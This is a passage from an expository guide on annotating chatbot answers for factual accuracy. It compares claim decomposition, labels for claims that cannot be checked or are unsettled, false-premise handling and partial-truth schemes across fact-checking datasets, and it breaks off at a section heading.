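Claimify works out what a sentence means before anyone looks for evidence. In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue for keeping these two steps separate. If one process fixes the claims for everybody, evaluators can't disagree merely because they read the sentence differently. Reviewers can also see whether a verdict came from the interpretation or from the evidence, and it may become possible to automate one step before the other.

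Another reason is that knowing the facts affects how people read. An annotator who knows that water boils at 100 °C at sea level may silently read that condition into claim 1, while one who has just looked up Everest may not. FActScore uses different people to cut answers into claims and to label those claims, which gives some protection against this.

Unlike Claimify, Evans and colleagues would score an ambiguous statement by weighting the score of each reading by how likely a listener is to adopt it, then adding up the results. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true of height and false of volume, so if nine listeners in ten think of height, it scores 0.9. This keeps the sentence in the evaluation, but a clear statement that is very probably true could also score 0.9. For labelling, it seems better to write down both readings and label each one.

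The separation can't be complete. John Smith's missing podcast only became a problem once someone found evidence about healthcare. An annotator who finds such a problem should be able to send the claim back for rewording, as long as the new wording comes from the answer and not from the evidence. Evaluators also need to see the surrounding text. Evans and colleagues want each claim judged in the context of earlier ones, and *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes an automatic version, in which the checker looks at each atomic fact a second time with the full original claim beside it.

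### How a cut changes what is true

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases where a checker judged a text correctly as a whole but incorrectly after it was split into claims. One sentence stated that France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas and deported 118 people because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron. Splitting it produced one claim about the visas and one about the deportations. Both claims could be true and the original sentence still false, because neither claim includes the reason it gave.

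Hu and colleagues fix this by putting the reason back into both claims. That restores the meaning, but if only the reason is wrong, the answer has two false claims and no true ones. It would be cleaner to use three claims, one about the visas, one about the deportations, and one saying that the criticism caused both.

In a stranger failure, a model was supposed to split up a sentence that credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It corrected the sentence instead, writing four claims that they did *not* found them. A checker would have marked all four claims true, even though the original sentence was false.

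Keeping conditions intact matters as much. If a chatbot writes "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C" and the cut drops "At sea level", a true claim becomes one that is false in the mountains. MedScore, a method for medical answers, is designed to keep such conditions attached. Adding "at sea level" to claim 1 of the boiling-point answer would be the opposite mistake, because the chatbot gave no condition and adding one would correct its answer before it is judged.

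Claim 4, "I think water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest", has two such words. Without "about", the claim gives exactly 70 °C, but water boils at 71 °C at the average air pressure there. "I think" is harder to handle, because keeping it makes the claim about the chatbot's opinion, while dropping it makes a cautious statement look confident. It is safest to keep the claim about water, including "about", and record "I think" separately as a sign of commitment.

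Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every new claim against the sentence it came from and deleting those that the sentence does not support. This catches additions like the World Bank denials but not omissions, since a claim that leaves something out, such as "France cancelled 183 visas", still follows from the original sentence. With current models such errors may be fairly rare. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on a checker for veterinary answers, examined 120 decompositions and found problems in 11, most of them minor. Five were slight shifts of meaning, and three were incomplete splits. Correcting the problems moved the scores of those 11 by 0.07 on average.

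### How finely to cut

How a sentence is split into claims affects its score, even when the split preserves its meaning. For example, "Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic" is wrong about two things, since Babbage was English and not a food critic. If the sentence is split into four claims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation, two are true and it scores 50%. If it is split into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and it scores 0%.

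Wanner and colleagues found the same effect at scale. They applied several decomposition methods to the same biographies, written by 12 language models, and the FActScore changed with the method. The finest method extracted an average of 42.3 claims that each biography actually made, and the coarsest extracted 20.0. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies split the text into claims in the same way.

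Studies conflict on whether splitting claims makes verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain from splitting short claims into two to four facts, which took two to four times as much computation. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports gains on all five of its test sets, from 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, where the claims are already simple, to 25.8 on complex scientific claims. But it describes its rule for combining the parts in two incompatible ways, once as a majority vote and once as a rule under which any refuted part makes the whole claim refuted. In Liu and colleagues' tests on short claims with the evidence supplied, checking each claim whole did best overall.

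Differences in text length and the buildup of errors probably explain much of the conflict. If a true claim is cut into four parts and a checker judges each part correctly 95% of the time, independently, it will pass all four about 81% of the time. Hu and colleagues varied both the length of the text and the number of pieces. For single sentences, the checker's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell from 0.94 uncut to 0.85 with nine pieces. For six-sentence texts, it rose from 0.68 uncut to 0.79 with two pieces, then fell back to 0.68 with nine.

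*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that cutting a claim into parts clearly helped when each part came with its own evidence. It made little difference or did harm when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

In most of these experiments, the task is to give one verdict on the original text. To find out *which* part of an answer is wrong, a checker still has to cut it into claims. Cutting only as far as the labels require and searching separately for each claim can limit the damage.

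### Splitting the claim about Celsius

Claim 3 was "In 1742 Anders Celsius set boiling at 100 and freezing at 0." It splits into three:

- **3a.** "Anders Celsius set the fixed points of his temperature scale in 1742." True.
- **3b.** "Anders Celsius set boiling at 100." False, because he set it at 0.
- **3c.** "Anders Celsius set freezing at 0." False, because he set it at 100.

Splitting the answer replaces a single "partially true" label with one true claim and two false ones, so a reader can see where the error is. Some partly true claims can't be split this way. For example, if only some restrictions have expired, "All restrictions expired" is partly true but can't be divided into a true part and a false part.

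Claim 3b has to be about what Celsius himself did. Rewording it as "The Celsius scale sets boiling at 100" would make it true, because the modern scale does set boiling at 100. The date belongs only in 3a. If the other two claims repeated it, a wrong year would make all three false.

One could also object that the chatbot made a single mistake, turning the scale upside down, but the split counts it as two false claims. Someone else might add a fourth claim, that Celsius put 100 degrees between the two points, which is true. Neither way of splitting the answer is wrong, so the rule has to be chosen before labelling starts. With the three-way split, the boiling-point answer has eight claims instead of six, which will matter when someone turns the labels into a score.

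## Telling claims that cannot be checked from claims not yet settled

After an answer is split into separate claims, the annotator will be unable to label some of them true or false, for one of two reasons. A claim may not be truth-evaluable, meaning that no evidence could show it to be true or false. Or it may be unsettled, meaning that it is a factual claim that the annotator's permitted sources neither support nor contradict. "Unverifiable" covers both, and some datasets use a single label for the two.

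Claims that cannot be checked, such as opinions, are worth separating from claims not yet settled because more searching might settle the second kind but not the first. A chatbot that makes many unsettled claims may also be inventing details, whereas it can give an opinion without inventing anything.

### Two questions, asked in order

The annotator can separate the two kinds of claim by first asking whether any evidence could decide the claim. If none could, the claim is not truth-evaluable and there is no point in searching. If some could, the annotator searches and then asks whether the admitted evidence decides the claim. If it doesn't, the claim is unsettled.

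Claim 5 of the boiling-point answer says that Anders Celsius had the idea for his temperature scale on a winter walk. A letter in which he described the walk would be strong evidence for this. He may never have written one, or it may be lost, but we can easily describe what it would look like, so the answer to the first question is yes. The sources admitted for this answer don't mention a walk, so the claim is unsettled. If a historian finds such a letter, the label will change.

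Claim 6 says that the Celsius scale is the most sensible one. Two people could agree on every fact about Celsius and Fahrenheit and still disagree with each other about this, because one wants water to freeze at 0 and the other wants smaller degrees for describing the weather. No letter or measurement would settle it, so the claim is not truth-evaluable. The claim "Most Swedes prefer the Celsius scale" is truth-evaluable, because a survey could settle it.

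A claim can be checked if evidence could settle it in principle, however hard that evidence is to get. If the test were whether an annotator could settle the claim in an afternoon, every hard question would count as an opinion. It also helps if the annotator writes down what evidence would settle the claim, such as a letter or a survey, because a second annotator then has something specific to disagree with. If the annotator can't think of any such evidence, the claim is probably not truth-evaluable.

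### Four subtypes in JSFactCheckBench

In JSFactCheckBench, Niwa and colleagues label claims that cannot be checked "unevaluable" and claims not yet settled "not enough information". Their guidelines divide unevaluable claims into four subtypes. The last column applies the first of the two questions to their examples.

| Subtype | Example (paraphrased) | Could evidence decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative term without a standard | Japan's government gives a large budget to scholarships for foreign students. | No, because "large" has no measure |
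| Hypothetical | If such an incident really happened, the truth will come out. | Perhaps, if the incident happened |
| Statement about the speaker | I cannot provide details about specific incidents or people. | Yes, by testing the chatbot |
| Value or norm | The government should be more transparent. | No |

As an exception, the annotator checks a claim of the first subtype in the ordinary way if the chatbot supplies a figure, a definition or a basis of comparison. For the scholarship claim, a budget of 22.2 billion yen would be enough. But evidence can confirm only the figure, not whether the budget is large, so the label "supported" does not cover the word "large".

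The hypothetical and the statement about the speaker don't fit the definition of "unevaluable" very well, because many "if" sentences can be checked and someone could find out what a chatbot is able to provide. Niwa and colleagues had a practical reason to set such statements aside, since a government web page is unlikely to describe a particular chatbot's limits. That puts the statements outside the dataset's scope but doesn't make them impossible to check.

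One example of a claim labelled "not enough information" is that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. A hospital record could settle this, but the candidate pages didn't. His date of birth is public and only the time is in doubt, but that single detail leaves the whole claim unsettled.

The 559 claims labelled "not enough information" make up 29.2% of the dataset, and the 175 labelled "unevaluable" make up 9.1%. These shares depend partly on how Niwa and colleagues combined the three annotators' labels. A claim was labelled "unevaluable" only if all three chose that label, so if two chose it and the third chose "not enough information", the claim counted as unsettled. The model that extracted the claims was also instructed to revise them until they were concrete and objectively verifiable, which probably removed some opinions before the annotators saw them.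 The share of claims in ordinary answers that cannot be judged true or false could therefore be well above 9%.

Another part of the combining rule lowered the share of unsettled claims. A single annotator who chose "supported" or "refuted" outweighed two who chose "not enough information". This seems reasonable, as that annotator normally had a passage to support the choice, but one person's misreading could decide the label.

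Niwa and colleagues also recorded whether each claim answered the user's question directly. Unevaluable claims made up about 5% of the direct answers and 24% of the claims that were irrelevant to the question, so a researcher who drops them loses little of what the user asked about. Dropping the unsettled claims would remove 140 of the 483 direct answers, or 29%.

### Dialogue turns that changed their label

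*VISTA* makes a similar distinction for chatbot conversations. It criticises an earlier benchmark, FineDialFact, for putting opinions and unsupported facts together under "not enough information". VISTA's own labels include "out of scope", mainly for subjective content, and "lacking evidence", for facts that the sources don't settle.

Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from 227 chatbot turns, each with a reference document. They marked 418 claims as verifiable, 227 as out of scope, 213 as lacking evidence, 22 as admissions of ignorance or refusals, and 8 as contradicted. Their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa and on the same scale. So trained people can apply these labels quite consistently, at least when they have identified the same claims and have one short document to compare them with.

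The earlier datasets had marked at least 82 of the turns as verifiable, and the students agreed with only 30 of those labels. The other 52 are the relabelled turns described earlier, of which 34 had a factual problem and 18 contained mostly opinion or uncertainty.

In one turn from the study, a speaker says, "I'm an engineer", claims to know a bit about accounting, and adds that modern accounting dates from 1494. The reference document confirms only the date. Someone judging the turn as a whole might well pass it because its one piece of encyclopaedic information is right, but checking each claim separately shows that the other two have no support. VISTA counts a turn as unverifiable if any claim in it is not verified, so the remark about the speaker's job is enough to change the label.

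So only 34 of the 52 turns are a real problem for the earlier labels. The other 18 mostly reflect a different view of what the label should cover. VISTA also acknowledges that its instructions may have produced some of the difference. Six turns went the other way, from unverifiable to verifiable, because earlier parts of the conversation supported them.

"Out of scope" is also wider than "not truth-evaluable". The instructions for VISTA's automatic version include the out-of-scope example that most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern. Another example is that the speaker has seen the *Mona Lisa*, which is a matter of fact. By the two questions above, both claims could have a true or false answer. The washing-machine claim would be unsettled, since market researchers could test it.

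Some models can tell the two labels apart. GPT-5 labelled 20 of the 213 lacking-evidence claims as out of scope, and 22 of the 227 out-of-scope claims as lacking evidence. The much smaller Mistral-7B labelled 105 of the 213 lacking-evidence claims as out of scope, so if a score depends on this distinction, the judge should be tested on whether it can make it.

### How specific is specific enough?

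Vague claims are harder to place than plain opinions. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, set out to find checkable statements in political speeches. They call a statement verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker, and their guidelines illustrate this with three versions of one sentence:

- "Birmingham is small" is not verifiable.
- "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is more verifiable, but doesn't say whether to compare area or population.
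- "Birmingham is small in population size, compared to London" tells the fact-checker exactly what to look up.

Annotators were asked whether a statement contained verifiable information and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". If they answered "maybe", they also said whether the statement leaned towards fact or opinion. Two PhD students independently labelled 816 sentences from speeches by US governors and reached a kappa of 0.69. On 140 tweets about COVID-19, kappa was 0.58. The disagreements came mainly from statements that mixed specific and vague wording. The students settled them by debating whether a fact-checker would have enough information to check the statement.

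It's hard to find a consistent rule in the results. One governor had promised that the state's roads would be "the envy of the nation". The experts judged this verifiable, because one could compare the roads with those of other states. Another governor called a COVID vaccination plan an "outrageous breach of our federal law". The experts leaned towards opinion, because people interpret laws differently and the governor hadn't named a provision. But the first governor didn't say what to compare either, and courts regularly decide whether a plan breaks federal law. Someone else could apply the same definition and reverse both verdicts. Ni and colleagues say they relied on critical thinking and common sense for such cases.

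A more mechanical approach is to list the reasonable precise meanings of the vague word and check whether they all give the same verdict. Birmingham is smaller than London in both area and population, so "Birmingham is small, compared to London" can be labelled true even though it names no measure. "Birmingham is small" is true compared with London but false compared with a village, and the sentence doesn't indicate which comparison is meant. If the rest of the answer doesn't either, the annotator can mark the claim as not truth-evaluable and note that it lacks a standard of comparison. People may still disagree about which meanings are reasonable, but listing them makes the source of the disagreement clear.

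### Refuted or unsettled?

Even a precise factual claim can be hard to label when the evidence points against it without ruling it out. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) presents about 26,000 claims, each requiring evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. Where a claim needed a human label, five crowd workers each chose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The researchers discarded the 2,222 claims on which fewer than three of the five agreed.

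The researchers then had another annotator label 100 claims. Only 63% of these labels matched the majority's. When they merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", agreement rose to 90%, so 27 of the 37 mismatches were between those two labels.

Merging labels can only raise raw agreement, but it also raises chance agreement. If the annotators had used all three labels equally often, kappa would have gone from about 0.45 to about 0.78, still a large improvement. The merger suited Jiang and colleagues because they were mainly studying how well models find evidence. It would be a poor choice for measuring truthfulness, since a chatbot that contradicts its sources would get the same label as one that goes beyond them. It's better to keep both labels and report agreement with and without the merger.

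Under HoVer's guidelines, annotators in doubt were to choose "not enough information" if the claim could be true given the paragraphs in front of them. One example is the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The evidence mentions a film by Christopher Nolan, who is English. This seems to contradict the claim, but Bale could have made another film that year. He did in fact star in *The Fighter*, by the American director David O. Russell, so an annotator who chose "refuted" would have rejected a true claim.

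Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, chose a less strict rule than FEVER's for their 87,026 claims about Wikipedia text and tables. Annotators labelled a claim "refuted" if they answered yes to the question "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" Under this rule "Shakira is Canadian" is refuted, whereas FEVER labelled it "not enough information". Aly and colleagues thought FEVER's label was unnatural when nothing in the article suggested a second citizenship.

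They applied the same reasoning to a claim that someone called Lamb owned five sheep, where the evidence says she had many animals, including four sheep. Strictly speaking, anyone with five sheep also has four, but people who say "four" usually mean exactly four. When in doubt, annotators were to choose "not enough information". The guidelines give the example of a claim that Shakira was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, where the evidence says she was diagnosed with diabetes at age ten. A specialist might reject the claim, but an ordinary reader wouldn't know to.

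Agreement between annotators on FEVEROUS, measured by kappa, was 0.65, slightly below FEVER's 0.68. It was 0.92 where two annotators had picked identical evidence and 0.11 where their evidence didn't overlap. Aly and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from finding evidence, not from judging it. This is probably right, but two people are more likely to pick the same evidence for an easy claim. Also, only 5% of the claims were labelled "not enough information", so the 0.92 mostly reflects how well people can tell "supported" from "refuted". Yet in a third of the disagreements between two annotators, one of them had chosen "not enough information".

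The label "not enough information" could also mean that an annotator had run out of time. Annotators were supposed to use it for any claim they had spent more than ten minutes on, so a slow searcher and a quick one could label the same claim differently without disagreeing about any evidence.

HoVer's question seems the better default for chatbot answers, because "false" is a serious verdict and the Bale example shows how easily it can be wrong. The main weakness of the FEVEROUS question, as Aly and colleagues recognise, is that the answer depends on what the annotator expects a Wikipedia page to mention. Shakira's article counts against the claim only if it would have mentioned Canadian citizenship had she held it.

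### When a fruitless search counts as evidence

How much a fruitless search counts against a claim depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the claim were true. Let *p* be the probability of finding a report if the event happened, and assume that nobody would report an event that didn't happen. By Bayes' rule, after a search that finds nothing,

odds that it happened = earlier odds × (1 − p)

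Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 50% chance that a national weather agency made a certain announcement. If a search would find a real announcement 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the odds to 0.05 to 1, or about 5%. The chance that a surviving source mentions Celsius's walk might be only 2%, so finding nothing would barely lower the probability that it happened, from 50% to 49.5%.

A fruitless search can refute a claim only if the claimed event would almost certainly have left a trace in the places searched. This is usually true of treaties and film releases but rarely of private thoughts and conversations.

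Under JSFactCheckBench's rule for denials, described earlier, a fruitless search counts as support. For example, if an annotator checks the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has *not* announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024 and finds no such announcement, they leave the evidence link empty and note that the search found nothing. The rule probably exists because no agency publishes a list of things it hasn't announced. Without such a rule, many sensible denials would never be settled.

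In this example, the rule works fairly well, because weather agencies publicise their forecasts and the approved sites include government and news pages. But the rule doesn't require annotators to check whether the pages would have reported the event, so it also allows them to accept the denial of Celsius's winter walk. An annotator also sees ten pages at most and no PDF files, so the search could miss even an official announcement.

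Sometimes there is better evidence for a denial than silence. Another claim in the dataset was that no decision to abolish a gift-tax exemption in 2024 had been announced. The annotators found a page saying that the annual gift-tax system would remain in place, which supports the denial directly. Annotators should look for a statement like this first. If they find none, they can treat silence as evidence, but only after naming the place where a report would have appeared and confirming that they looked there. They have to apply the same standard to the opposite claim, so silence that is strong enough to support "the agency has not announced it" also refutes "the agency has announced it".

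### Claims with a false premise

Suppose the chatbot had added that Celsius gave his Nobel Prize money to Uppsala University. Celsius died in 1744, and the first Nobel Prizes date from 1901. The sentence is clearly wrong, but there is an old dispute about whether to call it false.

The usual example is "The present king of France is bald." Bertrand Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), held that every statement of this form about the present king of France is false. In his analysis, the sentence means that exactly one person is king of France and that this person is bald. In symbols, with K for "is now king of France" and B for "is bald":

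∃x [K(x) ∧ ∀y (K(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x)]

No *x* satisfies K, so the whole statement is false. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that a speaker who uses this sentence presupposes, or takes for granted, that France has a king rather than asserting it. *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* summarises his view that if there is no king, nobody can use the sentence to say anything true or false.

They also disagree about the denial, "The king of France is not bald." Russell's analysis gives it two readings. It can mean that there is a king and he has hair, which is false, or that there is no bald king of France, which is true. For Strawson, the denial has the same false premise as the original and is also neither true nor false.

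The claim about the Nobel money is false on Russell's view. In most schemes, the label nearest to Strawson's view is "not truth-evaluable". That label would group a claim about an invented prize with opinions about temperature scales, even though evidence has shown that something is wrong with the claim. Strawson may well be right about how people use such sentences, but Russell's label is more useful for measuring truthfulness.

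Denials need extra care under either view. "Celsius never spent his Nobel Prize money" is true on Russell's second reading. It would also count as supported under the JSFactCheckBench rule, because no page reports that he spent the money. A reader would still believe that he had won the prize.

The simplest solution is to make the premise a separate claim when splitting the answer into claims. VISTA does this: from "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it extracts both the statement about the speaker and the claim about embroidery. In the same way, "Celsius won a Nobel Prize" becomes a separate claim, labelled "false". The annotator can then mark the claim about the money as resting on a false premise and leave it out of the count, so that one invention isn't treated as two errors.

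Certain words help annotators spot premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists definite descriptions, such as "the king of France", and factive verbs, such as "know" or "regret", which take for granted that what follows is true. A quick test is to negate the sentence and see what it still implies. For example, "Celsius did not give his Nobel Prize money to the university" still implies that he had prize money.

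Some sentences with false premises sound plainly false to almost everyone. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, the philosopher Stephen Yablo recounts that Strawson himself noticed this about "The king of France is behind that door." Yablo largely accepts the linguist Kai von Fintel's explanation that such a sentence contains a second falsehood that doesn't depend on the premise. Someone can open the door and find no king there, whether or not France has a king. If a chatbot said that Celsius's Nobel medal was in a particular display case, an annotator could look in the case and label the claim false without taking a side in the dispute over false premises.

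According to Tensmeyer (2012), *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, Russell thought his dispute with Strawson over the word "false" was purely verbal. If he was right, a labelling project can choose either convention, but it has to state its choice in its guidelines. Otherwise, two annotators could agree that Celsius never won a Nobel Prize and still label the claim about his prize money differently.

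## Labelling claims that are partly true

Among claims that can be checked and settled, some are partially true, meaning that some of their content is right and some is wrong, missing or misleading. Many schemes have a middle label for these claims, such as "partially supported" or "half true". Annotators use this label for at least five different problems, and splitting the claim reliably removes only one of them.

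### Five ways to be partly true

A claim can be partly right and partly wrong, such as "In 1742 Anders Celsius set boiling at 100 and freezing at 0". Splitting this one gives a true claim (the year) and two false ones (the numbers), so each can be labelled simply true or false.

A figure can also be nearly right. Suppose a chatbot says flatly that water boils at 70 °C on the summit of Everest, where the average air pressure implies about 71 °C. The claim has only one number, so the annotator can't split it into true and false parts and needs a tolerance instead. If the tolerance is a percentage, the label can depend on the unit. An error of one degree is 1.4% of 71 °C but only 0.3% of the same temperature in kelvins (344 K), so the claim would fail a 1% tolerance in Celsius and pass it in kelvins. Percentages make sense for populations or budgets, but for temperatures it is better to fix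 the tolerance in degrees.

An answer can be incomplete even if everything in it is correct. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a question about when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The answer being judged is 28 July 1923. The reference answer has the same date but adds that work on the arch began only on 26 October 1928. Splitting the judged answer into claims doesn't reveal this omission, because its one claim is true. To find it, someone has to split the *reference* and check which of its parts the judged answer covers.

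Some claims are too strong as written but would be true if weakened. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who writes that a new method outperforms all baselines (the existing methods it is compared with), when the paper under review shows that it outperforms most of them. It seems better to keep this claim whole and write the supported version next to it than to split it into a separate claim for each baseline. If the method beat nine of ten baselines, splitting would produce nine true claims and one false one, although the reviewer made a single claim and it was false.

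A true statement can mislead by leaving something out. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives the example "Alice has never lost an election", where the evidence shows that Alice has only ever run unopposed. Splitting the claim doesn't help, because every word is accurate but a reader will still infer that Alice has beaten somebody. The annotator can write that inference as a separate claim and label it false. But the speaker never said it, and another annotator might infer something else, so the inferred claim should be kept apart from the claims the speaker made.

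### How schemes combine the parts

Published schemes differ most in what they do with a claim whose parts deserve different labels.

In *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared sentences from Wikipedia with the web pages those sentences cite. A language model split each sentence into smaller claims, three on average, and crowd workers labelled each claim "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported". The whole sentence was labelled supported if all its claims were supported, not supported if none had any support, and partially supported otherwise.

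AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Its annotators also split a claim if the parts come apart easily. When the parts are too entangled to split, Schlichtkrull and colleagues give these rules:

- If one part is refuted and the other lacks evidence, the whole claim is refuted.
- If one part is supported and the other lacks evidence, the whole claim gets "not enough evidence".
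- If the claim says that one thing caused another, the label applies to the causal link and not to either part.

The first two rules treat the parts as if the word "and" joined them. Put the labels in the order refuted < not enough evidence < supported, and the whole claim gets the lowest label among its parts:

label(A and B) = min(label(A), label(B))

By this logic, a claim with one supported part and one refuted part is refuted, although the guidelines don't list that case. Under the WiCE rules, the same claim would be partially supported. So would a claim with one supported part and one part that the source doesn't mention, because WiCE counts both contradicted and unmentioned parts as "not supported". A reader who sees "partially supported" therefore can't tell whether the rest of the claim is false or just unproven.

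*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims that lack some evidence from claims that are partly false by scoring them from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that the evidence fully supports the claim, −1 that it fully refutes it, and 0 that the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Between 0 and 1, the claim is probably partly true, some evidence is missing, and no part is likely to be false. Between −1 and 0, some parts are probably true but the claim as a whole must be false, so one false part is enough to make the score negative.

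The scored examples that come with these definitions don't always follow them. One claim is that the Indian film star Raj Kapoor was in hospital for about a month. According to the evidence, he collapsed and was rushed to hospital, where cardiologists could not save him. The example scores this claim −0.1. The evidence doesn't include the length of his stay, so it makes the month slightly doubtful without showing it to be false. Here −0.1 seems to measure how *likely* the claim is to be false, while the definition uses negative scores for claims that are certainly false in some part. Two careful annotators could easily use the scale in these two ways and give the same claim quite different scores.

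### What counts as a reason for the middle label

AVeriTeC has no general label for partial truth. Its fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", is for claims that mislead without being refuted, such as the one about Alice's elections. It also covers claims on which sources disagree and claims about situations that have changed. For example, "Alice is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies" gets this label if she supports them now but used to oppose them, whereas "Alice has always been a strong supporter" is labelled as refuted. About 6% to 8% of the claims in each part of the dataset have the fourth label.

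It is odd to use the same label for misleading claims and for claims on which sources disagree. An annotator who calls a claim misleading knows the facts and objects to how the speaker selected them, but when sources disagree, the annotator may not know the facts. Anyone who wants to count misleading claims would have to go back through every claim with that label and separate the two kinds.

Peerify, a set of 800 claims from reviews of machine-learning papers, labels a claim "partially supported" when the paper supports only a qualified or incomplete version of it. This label is hard to separate from "not supported", which Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues use when the paper contradicts the claim. In the baselines example, both definitions fit a paper in which the new method loses to one baseline, because the paper supports the qualified version ("most baselines") and contradicts the claim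 as written ("all baselines").

Zhang labels an answer partially supported even if its only fault is that it leaves something out. Most of the incomplete answers in his test set contain no known error. These answers come from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose answers must cover several readings, and QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists. Zhang made them by keeping only the first half of what the full answer should contain. For example, one QAMPARI question asks for "something that Saipa manufactured" (Saipa is a car maker). An answer that names two of its cars counts as partial because the reference lists five, even though the question asks for only one.

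*CHEF* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 10,000 Chinese claims, most of them from fact-checking sites, labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Under the guidelines, annotators use "not enough information" whenever a fact-checker concluded that the claim was mostly true, partially true, mostly false or a mixture. The researchers chose three labels because studies of journalism had found that people assign finer labels inconsistently.

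Putting partly true claims under "not enough information" may well have made CHEF's labelling more consistent, but the label's name is misleading, because a fact-checker who calls a claim half true usually has plenty of information. The label also mixes these claims with ones that really are unsettled. The researchers discarded the 5.6% of claims for which annotators found no relevant evidence, which suggests that a good many of the claims left under the label have mixed verdicts. A chatbot that called one of these claims "partly true" would be right, but a test based on CHEF would mark it wrong.

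The table applies the six sets of rules to three claims. Suppose the evidence confirms the year 1742, contradicts the figure of 100, and doesn't mention a walk. For the bridge, it gives both the general starting date and the later date for the arch.

| Scheme | "In 1742 Celsius set boiling at 100." | "Celsius devised his scale in 1742, on a winter walk." | "Construction of the bridge started on 28 July 1923." |
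|---|---|---|---|
| Kamoi and colleagues, WiCE | partially supported | partially supported | supported |
| Schlichtkrull and colleagues, AVeriTeC | refuted | not enough evidence | supported |
| Walden and colleagues | between −1 and 0 | between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, Peerify | partially supported or not supported | partially supported | supported |
| Hu and colleagues, CHEF | not enough information, if a fact-checker calls it mostly false | not enough information | supported |
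| Zhang | left to the judge | left to the judge | partially supported |

The claim about boiling at 100 could be labelled partially supported, refuted or lacking enough information, depending on the scheme, even though nobody disputes what Celsius did. The bridge claim gets the best available label in every scheme except Zhang's, which tests whether an answer is complete. A statement such as "20% of the model's claims were partially true" therefore means very little without the rule used to assign that label.

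### Where annotators disagree

Annotator agreement differs considerably between the schemes, and the middle label explains only some of the difference. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62 for WiCE's labels on the small claims. It was 0.54 in the Wikipedia study, in which two researchers scored each of 160 claims from −1 to 1. For CHEF, which specifies how to label mixed verdicts, five annotators per claim reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 on 310 claims. CHEF's figure is the highest, but its annotators worked from articles in which a fact-checker had already reached a conclusion, which made their task easier regardless of how mixed verdicts were labelled.

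A second group of annotators relabelled 100 AVeriTeC claims, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a kappa of 0.619. This version of kappa assumes that people labelling at random would use all four labels equally often, and so would agree 25% of the time. The two groups therefore gave the same label to about 71% of the claims. Around 60% of AVeriTeC's claims are labelled refuted, so chance agreement is probably higher than 25%. Fleiss's kappa, which accounts for how often each label is used, was 0.503.

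Peerify has the most direct evidence about the "partially supported" label. Two people labelled 300 of its claims and reached a kappa of about 0.96, which is high for a task with this much room for judgement. The researchers then compared the labels these two people settled on with the dataset's mostly automatic labels. The two sets differed on 29 claims, mostly over where partial support begins and ends. For 20 of those claims, one set had "partially supported" and the other did not. For only three, one set had "supported" and the other "not supported".

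Which claims count as partly true depends heavily on the evidence used. Two language models, with a person to break ties, labelled all 800 Peerify claims twice, first using the authors' replies to reviewers as evidence and then using the paper itself. They labelled 310 claims partially supported based on the replies but only 93 based on the paper, where another 359 were impossible to determine. The two sets of labels matched on just 22% of the claims. This makes sense because authors often concede part of a criticism and dispute the rest in their replies, whereas the paper was written before anyone had raised the criticism.

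One person can also change the standard without meaning to. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand, including ten of the incomplete ASQA answers and ten of the incomplete QAMPARI lists. He kept all ten lists as partially supported, but judged nine of the ten ASQA answers fully supported because what they said was correct. One of them gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. It had counted as partial because the reference also gave the date Congress passed the amendment, which the question hadn't asked for.

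This also matters for automatic judges. Zhang tested language models that split the answer into claims and checked each one, judged the answer as a whole, or split the reference into parts and looked for each one in the answer. The table shows how many of the 200 incomplete ASQA answers each judge correctly labelled as partial.

| Judge | Splits the answer | Judges it whole | Splits the reference |
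|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

Splitting the reference looks far better only if the label is meant to measure completeness. Splitting the answer matched Zhang's own labels for the 60 answers slightly more often with all three models (54 times against 50 for Claude Opus 4.6, for example), though those labels come from one person. In another test, two models wrote 100 full answers to ASQA questions, and the judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of them as complete. Some of those answers may really have missed something, but a standard that most ordinary answers fail is not very useful for measuring truth.

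### The scales of professional fact-checkers

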